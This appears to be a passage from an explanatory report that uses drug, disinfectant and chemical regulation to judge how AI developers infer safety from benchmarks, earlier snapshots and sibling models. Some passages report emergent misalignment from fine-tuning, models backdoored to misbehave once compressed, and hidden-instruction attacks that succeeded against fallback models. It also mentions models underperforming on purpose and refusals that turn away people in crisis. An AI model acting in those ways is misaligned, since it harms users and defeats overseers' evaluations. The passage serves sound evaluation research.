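The equality is much harder to satisfy than the inequalities because it requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogate. Two patients with the same reading must face the same risk, whether or not they took the drug. CAST cannot have met this condition. If deaths had depended only on extra beats, the patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed would have died less often than the others.

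### Why correlation between patients is not enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors treat 1,000 heart patients with a drug and leave 1,000 similar patients untreated.

| | Untreated patients | Deaths | Treated patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many extra beats | 500 | 50 (10%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |
| Few extra beats | 500 | 20 (4%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 70 (7%) | 1,000 | 106 (10.6%) |

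In both groups, patients with few extra beats die less often, so the surrogate and the outcome correlate. The drug also improves the surrogate, raising the share of patients with few extra beats from 50% to 90%. Applying the death rates of untreated patients to this new mix gives a forecast of 46 deaths. The actual number is 106, because the drug raises every patient's risk of death by six percentage points through another route, an effect that could not be learned from any amount of data on untreated patients.

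Weir and Taylor describe how such failures happen. The surrogate may accompany the disease without causing the outcome, or it may lie on only one of several paths to the outcome. The treatment may also have effects unrelated to the disease. A chatbot's benchmark score could similarly improve while more people come to harm. Suppose a developer trains the chatbot to refuse more questions about overdoses, and its refusal rate on a benchmark rises. Some of the people asking are in crisis, and after a flat refusal they may go to a worse source or never see the helpline number that a fuller answer would have included.

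### Testing a surrogate across many trials

Prentice's equality is hard to verify. A researcher has to show that the treatment has no remaining effect once the surrogate is known, and a small trial can easily miss an effect that exists. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives this lack of statistical power as a main reason statisticians turned to data from many trials. Meeting the criteria doesn't prove causation either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that a common cause may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

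The later method takes two numbers from each randomised trial: αᵢ, the effect of the treatment on the surrogate in trial i, and βᵢ, its effect on the outcome. The researcher plots one point per trial and fits a line:

βᵢ = a + b·αᵢ + eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the distance of each trial from the line. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate determines its effect on the outcome, and an R² of 0 means that the first doesn't help predict the second. The intercept a should be close to zero, because a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate shouldn't change the outcome either.

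This differs from the correlation between surrogate and outcome across patients within one trial. In the invented example, patients with better readings live longer, but the whole trial contributes a single data point, with a better surrogate and a worse outcome.

Weir and Taylor rank biological plausibility as the weakest evidence for a surrogate, followed by an association in observational studies. The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials in which treatments that changed the surrogate also changed the outcome. For the highest rank, the trials should cover the same disease and the same class of treatment as the new use. IQWiG, Germany's institute for assessing treatments, treats a surrogate as highly reliable only if the lower bound of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72).

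Drug regulators often fall well short of this standard, so an AI developer who asks for the same latitude as a drug company is asking for lenient treatment. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 American cancer drug authorisations based on surrogates, in which 61% had no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival and only 5% had a consistently high one. They also cite a comparison in which treatment effects were 28% to 48% larger in trials using surrogates than in trials that measured what happened to patients.

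By this ranking, many safety benchmarks would start at the bottom. Anthropic's benchmark of harmful election requests, for example, seems to rest on plausibility, because a model that refuses to write false voting instructions probably does less damage to elections than one that complies. That is a reason to run the test, but a developer can't infer from it how much damage a five-point improvement prevents.

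### Accelerated approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts surrogate measures at two levels of evidence. According to its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, a marker that is "known to predict clinical benefit", such as LDL cholesterol for heart disease, can support ordinary approval. A marker that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval, which the agency introduced in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic. The FDA reserves this route for serious illnesses with few good treatments.

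*Accelerated Approval of New Drugs for Serious or Life-Threatening Illnesses* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a company that receives early approval to keep studying the drug to verify its benefit wherever the link between the surrogate and the benefit is uncertain. The FDA can withdraw the drug if that study fails or if the company does not pursue it with due diligence.

Accelerated approval has a mixed record. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) counts 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Half became full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years. The pathway gave patients early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, a leukaemia drug. The FDA also used it in 2021 to approve aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, and three of its outside advisers resigned over the decision. By 2022, confirmatory trials were behind schedule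 for 35 of the 104 drugs still awaiting confirmation. Congress then let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way at the time of approval, and the agency now wants labels to describe the uncertainty about benefit.

The FDA may be growing more cautious. Its June 2026 draft guidance says that measuring the clinical outcome "is preferred when feasible". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reads this as a possible sign of a wider shift on accelerated approval.

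An AI developer could borrow the arrangement by publishing a provisional safety claim, naming a study meant to confirm it, starting that study before release, and withdrawing the claim if the study fails or never finishes. The main obstacle is timing, because a three-year study would finish after the developer had replaced the model several times. The justification is also weaker for many products. Patients with a fatal disease may reasonably accept a doubtful drug because they have nothing else, but someone who wants to know whether to see a doctor about a headache can already use a search engine or call a nurse.

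### Benefit from a surrogate, safety from exposure

Accelerated approval relaxes the requirements for evidence that a drug works, but the company must still have enough evidence that it is safe. PharmTech's *FDA Releases Guidance on Accelerated Approvals* quotes the FDA as requiring "the same statutory standards for safety and effectiveness" for accelerated and traditional approval. Companies mostly have to establish safety by giving the drug to people and observing the effects.

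The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline agreed on by European, American and Japanese regulators, covers drugs for long-term conditions that do not threaten life. It calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year, at the doses patients will use.

These numbers provide only modest assurance. If none of the 100 people followed for a year has a serious reaction, the true yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%. Under the guideline, companies are not expected to characterize reactions before approval if they occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. But the guideline says a larger group may be necessary if the evidence of benefit comes from a surrogate, because the benefit to be weighed against any harm is then less certain.

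Regulators have good reason to treat benefit and harm differently. A company usually knows how its drug is supposed to help, so it can choose a marker of that mechanism. But a drug can cause harm through any mechanism, including ones nobody has thought of. In CAST, counting extra heartbeats was a fair way to check whether the drugs did what their makers intended, but it did not measure their other effects.

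Regulators use surrogates for harm mainly as a reason to stop a drug. Lane and Tinker describe how companies screen new drugs for a dangerous heart rhythm by measuring a current in heart cells and the QT interval, a stretch of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram. The screening has kept hazardous drugs off the market, but it has also flagged some harmless ones. It is less reliable for showing that a drug is safe. In a trial of the heart drug d-sotalol, doctors doubled the dose if the QT interval stayed under a set limit, and 5.0% of patients on the drug died, compared with 3.1% on placebo. Lane and Tinker say it would be inconceivable for a modern trial to allow intervals as long as this one did.

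For AI, this suggests that a bad benchmark result is a reason to hold a model back, but a good one isn't proof that the model is safe. Developers have one advantage over drug companies, because a popular chatbot reaches 1,500 people almost at once, but they usually don't learn what happened to those people afterwards. For example, a log may show that the model advised someone with chest pain to rest, but not whether that person survived.

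### HealthBench Professional as a surrogate

OpenAI makes an unusually explicit case for HealthBench Professional in the GPT-6 Astra card. HealthBench is its public test of how well and safely a model answers health questions, and the Professional version is for clinicians' use. OpenAI reports that improvements on the Professional version have been "much more predictive" of improvements on other held-out evaluations than improvements on older versions. It thinks the original is nearing a noise ceiling, where differences between scores reflect flaws in the grading more than differences between models. From GPT-5.5 to Astra, the score on the original rose from 56.5 to 58.3, and the score on the Professional version rose from 51.8 to 64.7.

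OpenAI's argument has the right form because it relates improvements on the benchmark to improvements on other evaluations, as the trial-level method does. This is a stronger argument than noting that good models score well on everything. But OpenAI gives no figure for the strength of the relation, and the benchmark is shown to predict only the results of other evaluations. Similarly, if the CAST investigators had shown that a new heart monitor agreed with older ones, that would have made a quirk of one monitor less likely, but it would have been no evidence about whether patients with fewer extra beats live longer.

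### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared models' benchmark scores with what happens when people use the models. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each of them up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors had listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website.

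When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

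| | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model named one while talking to a person | Relevant conditions the person then listed, on average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Command R+ ranked last on its own and first in conversation, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the order may not mean much, but the drop from one column to the next is much too large for chance to explain.

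Some information was lost in what people told the models, and some in what they took from the answers. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were not very good at picking the right ones. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

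Bean and colleagues also asked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how people did, and in several cases a score above 80% corresponded to a human result below 20%. They also had GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results varied much less. A slope of 1 between simulated and human scores would mean that they rose together point for point. The slope was between 0.20 and 0.33 for the choice of response, depending on the model, and around zero for the conditions.

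The Astra card reports mental health tests built on simulated users. OpenAI says these simulated conversations reflect real ones better than fixed dialogues do, which is believable. The Oxford results are still a reason to check simulated users against real people before relying on them.

Bean and colleagues collected the trial's data between August and October 2024, so its results provide little direct evidence about the models of late 2026, which might do far better. They say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will carry over to real users. Three models are also too few to estimate a trial-level R². The participants were reasoning about a written case rather than an illness of their own, so choosing the right response is itself a surrogate for staying healthy.

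### What validation against patients would take

To validate HealthBench Professional properly, researchers would need to compare many pairs of models with different scores. For each pair, they would randomly assign which model each patient's doctor consulted, then record missed diagnoses, complications and deaths over the following months. They would then plot the difference in patients' outcomes against the difference in benchmark scores.

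Ten comparisons would not be enough, even if the correlation between the two differences were as high as 0.95. The lower end of the confidence interval would be about 0.80, below the German cut-off of 0.85. Reaching the cut-off would take about fifteen comparisons, and more after allowing for error in each measured difference. Each comparison would also have to be large. Researchers would need roughly 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in some serious harm from 1 in 1,000 patients to 2 in 1,000.

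The same data would show how large a gain in score must be to predict any improvement in the outcome. Statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect. Astra scored 4.2 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, but without such data nobody can say whether that is enough to make a difference to a patient.

Few developers will pay for all this, and perhaps none should before every release. A cheaper study, taking weeks instead of months, could measure whether doctors make better decisions with the model. The developer could then limit its claim to doctors' decisions and make none about patients' health.

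### How training against a benchmark can break the relation

Even a validated benchmark can stop being a reliable surrogate once developers train against it. A model's score can be written as X = A + G, where A is the skill that helps patients and G is everything else that earns marks, such as length. If A has a standard deviation of 10 points among past models, G has a standard deviation of 3, and the two vary independently, then the score correlates with skill at 0.96, and each extra point of score predicts about 0.92 extra points of skill.

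Suppose a developer now trains a model to maximise X. A point of G raises the score as much as a point of A, so training will tend to increase whichever is easier to gain. If the new model gains 12 points and 10 of them are G, the old relation predicts that skill rose by 11 points, but it rose by only 2. If the padding also buries the advice to call an ambulance, skill can fall while the score rises, just as the surrogate improved in CAST while the patients' outcomes got worse. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law.

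OpenAI warns that long answers can raise HealthBench scores artificially because they have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. It therefore deducts 1.47 points on the Professional version for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5, whose answers averaged 3,818 characters, lost 5.4 points, and Astra, whose answers were shorter, lost 3.5. OpenAI could correct for length because it knew to look for it, but other ways of raising scores without helping anyone may be harder to spot.

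Developers can also keep some tests separate from training. For Astra, OpenAI took half of its fixed attack prompts from an attacker program that had supplied no training data, and it built several of its alignment tests only after training had ended. A model can't have memorised items like these. The protection weakens if the developer repeatedly uses the same held-out test to choose between candidate models, since this is a slower way of optimising for the test. It also does little about a flaw that the held-out test shares with the training, such as a grader that gives higher scores to long answers in both.

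In medicine, evidence for a surrogate should come from the same class of treatment, and this rule applies to AI benchmarks too. A benchmark may have tracked patients' outcomes for models trained in one way. A new training method is arguably a new class of treatment, so the developer would have to check again, with people, whether the benchmark tracks outcomes before relying on it.

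## When results on one subject can support a claim about an untested one

Besides measuring the wrong thing, which is the worry with surrogate endpoints, a test can measure the right thing on the wrong subject. When a new virus spreads, a disinfectant maker knows it should measure whether its product kills that virus on a hard surface, but it may not be able to get the virus. Similarly, AI developers often have results for last month's version of a model, or for a larger model in the same family, and want to make a claim about the one they are releasing.

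### Disinfectants and new viruses

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally requires test data before a company may claim that its disinfectant works against a particular virus. In an outbreak, testing could take too long because laboratories may lack both samples of the virus and a standard way to test it. EPA's *Guidance to Registrants* (2016) therefore lets companies rely on results for other viruses, based on a ranking of how hard viruses are to kill.

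Small viruses without an outer membrane are the hardest to kill, because a resistant protein shell protects them. Larger viruses without a membrane have a similar shell, but their size makes them more vulnerable. Enveloped viruses are the easiest to kill, because most disinfectants damage their fatty outer membrane, and they can't infect anyone once it is damaged.

| New virus | What EPA must already have approved the product to kill |
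|---|---|
| Enveloped, such as a coronavirus or Ebola | One virus without an envelope, large or small |
| Large, without an envelope, such as an adenovirus | One small virus without an envelope |
| Small, without an envelope, such as enterovirus D68 | Two small viruses without envelopes, from different families |

The company needs more evidence for the last row because no tougher group exists. It has to argue from viruses about as hard to kill as the new one, and testing a second family makes it less likely that the result depends on a peculiarity of the first.

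EPA activated the process for the virus that causes COVID-19 on 29 January 2020. A product approved against an older human coronavirus could not use the same marketing statements unless it also had the special emerging-virus claim. For this purpose, EPA gave more weight to a result on a hard-to-kill but distantly related virus than to a result on a close relative.

EPA also controls the wording of the claim. The company says that its product works against "viruses similar to" the new one and tells buyers to follow the directions for the viruses it tested, so a careful buyer can see that the claim is an inference. The company may make the claim on its website, on social media, on telephone information lines and in technical literature for health workers, but not on the product label. It must wait until health authorities have identified the virus and recommended disinfecting surfaces.

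The permission normally ends 24 months after the outbreak notice. In May 2026, EPA's *Emerging Viral Pathogen Guidance and Status for Antimicrobial Pesticides* listed hantavirus and Ebola claims as expiring in May 2028 and mpox claims in August 2026. EPA had extended the COVID-19 claims indefinitely and promised at least six months' notice before ending them. A company loses the permission at once if EPA cancels its approval for the virus that supports the claim. EPA may also withdraw the permission if there is evidence that the product fails against any virus in an easier group.

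### Why a harder case covers an easier one

Suppose a disinfectant of strength *s* kills a virus of resistance *r* exactly when *s* ≥ *r*. A disinfectant that kills a virus with a resistance of 8 must then also kill one with a resistance of 3. Killing the less resistant virus shows only that the disinfectant's strength is at least 3, so it might not kill the more resistant one.

This works only if viruses have the same order of resistance to every product. If one chemical dissolves fat but barely affects protein, and another does the opposite, the order will differ between the two products. EPA's rule on withdrawal makes sense because a product that kills a tough virus but fails on an easy one is a counterexample to the ranking.

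For AI models, which case is harder depends on the claim. If a developer claims that its models cannot help build a weapon, the hard case is its most capable model with refusals removed. If it claims that a model refuses harmful requests, the hard case is a persistent attacker targeting the version with the fewest safeguards. A more capable model is not necessarily a harder case for refusals, because it might resist a trick that works on a smaller model from the same family. Good results on the larger model would then be weak evidence about the smaller one.

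### Animal data in place of human trials

Exposing volunteers to anthrax or nerve gas to test a treatment would be unethical. The FDA therefore adopted a rule, known as the Animal Rule, that lets it approve some drugs on evidence from animals that they work (FDA, 2002). According to FDA's *Animal Rule Summary*, the rule covers only products for serious conditions caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances, where neither a human trial nor a field study after a real exposure has been possible.

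Under FDA's *Approval based on evidence of effectiveness from studies in animals*, the regulation for biological products, the animal results must make a benefit in humans "reasonably likely". FDA relies on them only when four conditions hold:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance does harm and how the product prevents it.
2. The product works in more than one species whose response should predict the human one. A single species is enough if researchers have characterised it well as a model for people.
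3. The animal study measures something clearly related to the benefit wanted in people, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness.
4. Data on how the product behaves in animals and in humans allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

The fourth condition concerns dosage. A drug that works in rabbits is of little use if doctors cannot work out the equivalent dose for a patient, so the company needs some human data even without a human trial of effectiveness. FDA's *Animal Rule Information* adds that the company must still demonstrate safety in humans.

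FDA used the Animal Rule in 2012 to approve raxibacumab, an antibody against inhaled anthrax. At the chosen dose, 64% of infected monkeys survived in one study and 44% of infected rabbits survived in another, while none of the animals on placebo survived. The company tested safety in 326 healthy volunteers. Companies that use the rule must study the product's effects in people if an attack or accident makes this feasible and ethical, and must tell patients that the evidence of effectiveness came from animals.

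### Chemicals that resemble tested ones

European chemicals law allows a similar inference, called read-across. A company that must report a substance's hazards can sometimes use test results from a related substance. Annex XI of the EU's REACH regulation requires the substances to be similar in structure, so that their properties are likely to be similar or to follow a regular pattern. They might share a functional group (the part of a molecule that takes part in reactions), break down into the same products in the body, or form a series in which potency steadily increases.

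The borrowed results must also be good enough for classifying the substance or assessing its risk, and must cover the main things the missing test would have measured. If the length of exposure matters, the borrowed study must have lasted at least about as long as the missing one would have, so a company can't use a 28-day study where the law calls for 90 days. The company must document its reasoning, including why it expects results on the tested substance to predict results on the untested one. Showing that the two molecules have similar structures isn't enough, because a small structural difference can change toxicity a lot.

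### What the three rules have in common

Each of these rules starts with a reason the result should carry over, such as the fatty membrane, the action of a toxin, or a shared breakdown product. The company then has to justify the similarity in its own case. Where possible, the regulator also prefers evidence that errs on the side of caution, such as tests with a tougher virus or a longer exposure. The Animal Rule is weaker here because rabbits are not simply harder to treat than humans, and FDA makes up for this partly by asking for results from a second species.

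Regulators also have ways to find out if they were wrong. EPA's permission expires, FDA requires a later study, and the European Chemicals Agency can reject a read-across argument and demand the missing test.

AI developers have a weaker excuse for extrapolating than most of these companies. A disinfectant maker may have no sample of the virus, and a drug company cannot infect people with anthrax to test a drug. An AI developer has the finished model and could usually rerun the test on it. The obstacles are mostly time and money, which are real constraints when a test takes a panel of experts several weeks but hardly matter when a computer can run it overnight.

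### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses a basic difficulty with all such inferences, which he calls the extrapolator's circle. To apply a result from rats to people, a researcher has to know that the two respond alike. But it seems the researcher could know this only by already knowing how people respond, which would make the rat study unnecessary.

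Steel argues that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. A researcher works out the mechanism in the animal, then compares animal and human only at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. Late steps are especially useful because any earlier difference that affects the outcome must do so through them. Steel's example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. Without giving people cancer, researchers can compare how each species' liver processes the poison and how much of it ends up attached to DNA. By these measures, people look more like rats than mice.

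The method fails when researchers compare the wrong steps. In 2006, six volunteers in London received an antibody called TGN1412 at about one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, and all six suffered organ failure. The developers had checked that the antibody's target had the same binding site in both species. Later work suggested that a group of immune cells carries this target in humans but not in the monkeys.

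Two versions of a model usually share a design and most of their training, which is a good reason to expect similar behaviour. But researchers understand only fragments of how a model produces a refusal, so they often can't say which differences between the versions would matter. Steel's advice still helps a little, because a developer can list what changed between the tested version and the released one and rerun the tests those changes are most likely to affect.

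### A stronger sibling as the reference

In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk as very low. It reasoned that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated very low, and seems no worse aligned. Fable 5 serves as the harder case in this argument, as the tougher virus did in the earlier example.

The argument needs a reliable ranking. On Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, scored 161.3. Anthropic calls the two scores statistically indistinguishable. This is correct, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 is no stronger. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 5 points in Mythos 5's favour to about 7 in Opus 5's. Claude Sonnet 3.5 sits at 130 on this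 index and dates from June 2024, so 7 points is roughly five months of progress at the average pace since then. (The errors are probably related, because the models took many of the same tests, and the true interval may well be narrower.)

The standard way for a drug company to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one is to state in advance the largest shortfall it would tolerate, then show that the confidence interval for the difference excludes a shortfall that large. A developer claiming that one model is "no more capable" than another could likewise state in advance the largest increase in capability it would tolerate, then show that the interval excludes it.

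The ranking also changes from one task to another. Opus 5 built 99 complete exploits in a software hacking test, against 132 for Mythos 5, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better on automated biology tests. A lower rank in hacking therefore can't support a claim about biology. For evidence specific to biology, Anthropic gave each model a day to run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 finished, and Opus 5 twice got stuck checking its own work. The result is relevant because the shorter tests leave out long, open-ended projects, but it comes from three runs, and the Opus 5 runs used an early version of the model.

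Anthropic's case for testing Opus 5 less is also somewhat circular. It skipped expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, reasoning that the model does not push the frontier beyond Mythos 5, but those tests might have been the best way to find out whether it does. Skipping them would be easy to defend if the tests it did run had put Opus 5 clearly below Mythos 5, but in biology they did not.

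Anthropic relied less on results from the sibling model for alignment. A less capable model can easily behave worse than a more capable one, so ranking the models by capability would have provided little evidence about alignment. Anthropic therefore tested Opus 5's behavior directly, and it did better than its siblings on most of the alignment measures.

An assessment that relies on an earlier one also has to change when the earlier one does. Anthropic traced its assessment of Opus 5 back through Fable 5 to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk in September, so anyone still quoting the July rating for Opus 5 should probably have less confidence in it. It would help if developers listed which of their claims depend on which reference model, as EPA ties each disinfectant claim to named viruses.

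### Earlier snapshots without refusal training

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, at several points in training. They also make "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that refusals would have lowered the scores on some of its biology tests, so it took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. (A summary a few pages before says that all these evaluations used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. The more detailed account is presumably the right one.)

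The tested version therefore differed from the released one in at least two ways. Its refusals had been removed, which strengthens a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, since a model that won't answer can look as if it can't. But it was also an earlier snapshot, which weakens the claim because later training may have added ability.

The helpful-only version was also an imperfect upper limit, because it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic says some weaknesses its reviewers noticed, such as overoptimistic plans, may be more pronounced in that version. If so, the reviewers may have underestimated the released model's abilities.

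Anthropic describes the earlier snapshot as representative of the final one. A developer can check this fairly cheaply by running the same automated tests on both, substituting harmless tasks of similar difficulty where the final snapshot refuses. If the scores match, the developer can reasonably apply the results of an expensive trial with human experts on the earlier snapshot to the final one. If the final snapshot scores clearly better, the developer should repeat at least part of the trial.

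For Opus 5, Anthropic ran the automated biology and chemistry tests on several snapshots and reported the highest score on each test. That is sensible for a claim that the model lacks an ability, but for a claim that it behaves well, the cautious choice would be to report the worst result. A helpful-only snapshot cannot show that the released model refuses harmful requests, because Anthropic removed that behaviour from the snapshot.

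### The same model behind two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but Anthropic relaxes some of Fable's filters for the vetted users of Mythos. If Mythos 5.1 cannot complete a dangerous task, Fable 5.1 should not be able to either, and this is among the safest inferences from one model to another. The reverse inference, from a well-behaved Fable 5.1 to Mythos 5.1, is weaker because Fable's good behavior may depend on filters that Anthropic relaxes for Mythos users.

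Extra safeguards can introduce a weakness. When Fable's filters flag a request, the product may pass it to an older model. In tests where attackers hid instructions in web pages, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against one of these fallback models, including 20 against Claude Opus 4.8. In coding tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 was against a fallback model. So a good result for Mythos 5.1 on hidden instructions would not be a cautious estimate for Fable 5.1, even though Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic would have to test the whole product, including the fallback.

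### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

European rules explicitly allow developers to use evidence about one model to argue that another is safe. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, drafted by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others, covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company can demonstrate that the large model is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it may not have to repeat the whole process for each.

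The company first needs a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The company must also know the model well, which the Code assumes if the company built it, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exception for older models is generous, because they can qualify without having gone through the full risk assessment.

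The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
2. On relevant up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
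3. No known difference between the models, for example in design, tendencies or safeguards, could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and the company has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

A company that meets the conditions does not have to bring in independent evaluators to assess that risk before release, or give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards. It may also be exempt from publishing a summary of its safety report. It still has to run the benchmarks, assess the risk itself, and justify to the AI Office its comparison with the reference model. If that model no longer qualifies as a reference, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

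Under the second condition, a lower score counts as safer. This suits tests of dangerous ability, where it resembles EPA's ranking, but it would make no sense for a refusal benchmark, where a lower score means more harmful answers. It is also doubtful for the risk of losing control of a model, because a weaker model might be easier to confuse or might underperform on purpose. The third condition should catch some of these cases, but only where the company knows about the difference.

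The allowance for minor gains could cause trouble if each model may be slightly stronger than its reference and then become the reference for the next. Ten small gains could then add up to a large one that no outside evaluator has examined. The most natural reading of the Code rules this out, since a model that skipped parts of the full assessment has not completed it and so cannot serve as a reference. It would be better if the Code stated this explicitly.

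### Fine-tuned models

Many people use versions of a model that its developer never tested, because companies fine-tune models, or train them further, on their own data. These companies may not expect fine-tuning to affect safety. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A company that looked only at the code in its training data could easily miss this difference.

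A developer's safety score for the original model may overstate the safety of fine-tuned versions. One solution is to test the worst alteration the developer can produce. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's High threshold in both fields. This result supports claims about milder alterations, much as a result on a tough virus supports claims about an easier one. It doesn't cover an attacker who trains models better than OpenAI did, and OpenAI cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

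In its 2025 report on Code World Model, another model with downloadable weights, Meta compared the model with other open models and found it weaker. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. The comparison gives some support to a safety claim, because an attacker could fine-tune the other models too. But that support depends on Code World Model gaining no more from such training than the other models would, which Meta did not test.

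### Compressed models

Compression usually means storing a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, tested 66 compressed versions of four models. They found that compression can weaken safety training and that no method was consistently best across models and benchmarks. A developer therefore can't check one compressed version and assume the rest will behave the same.

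An attacker can also exploit the gap between a tested model and its compressed version. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira and colleagues built models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved once a user compressed them with a popular tool. In one scenario, the rate of insecure code rose by 88.7 percentage points after compression. Testing the full-precision model would have revealed almost nothing. Full-precision results are safer evidence that a compressed model lacks a dangerous ability, because compression tends to make a model somewhat weaker.

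### Changed instructions

A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X for several hours. The company blamed outdated instructions that an update had restored, and said the underlying model was not the cause. A safety score measured under the model's usual instructions would not have predicted what users saw that day.

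Good safety instructions can also make a model look safer than it will be where they are absent. In long conversations about biological weapons, 73% of Mythos 5.1's responses were safe without the safety instructions from Anthropic's chat site, and 89% were safe with them. The score without the instructions is therefore probably a cautious estimate for the chat site. The size of the effect can differ between models. On the same kind of test, Fable 5 had scored 94% without the instructions and 92% with them, so a developer who had studied only that model would have concluded that they made almost no difference.

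## Checking that a safety benchmark measures what its name says

A developer can test the exact model it releases, under the instructions its users will get, and still measure the wrong property. A bias benchmark might mostly measure careful reading, and a refusal benchmark might give a high score to a model that refuses everything. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the property the test is named after.

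The idea comes from psychology. Nobody can hold a ruler against extraversion, so a psychologist who writes a questionnaire about it needs some other way to show that it works. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out how to do this in 1955, and Samuel Messick later treated construct validity as the overarching idea, with other kinds of validity as evidence for it. A reader of a model card can get most of the way with four questions:

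1. Has anyone defined the property?
2. Do the test items cover it?
3. Does the score move with other measures of the same property? (Psychologists call this convergent validity.)
4. Does the score stay apart from measures of other properties? (This is discriminant validity.)

Whether the score also forecasts behaviour in use is a separate matter, predictive validity, which takes data from outside the test.

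### Whether anyone has defined the property

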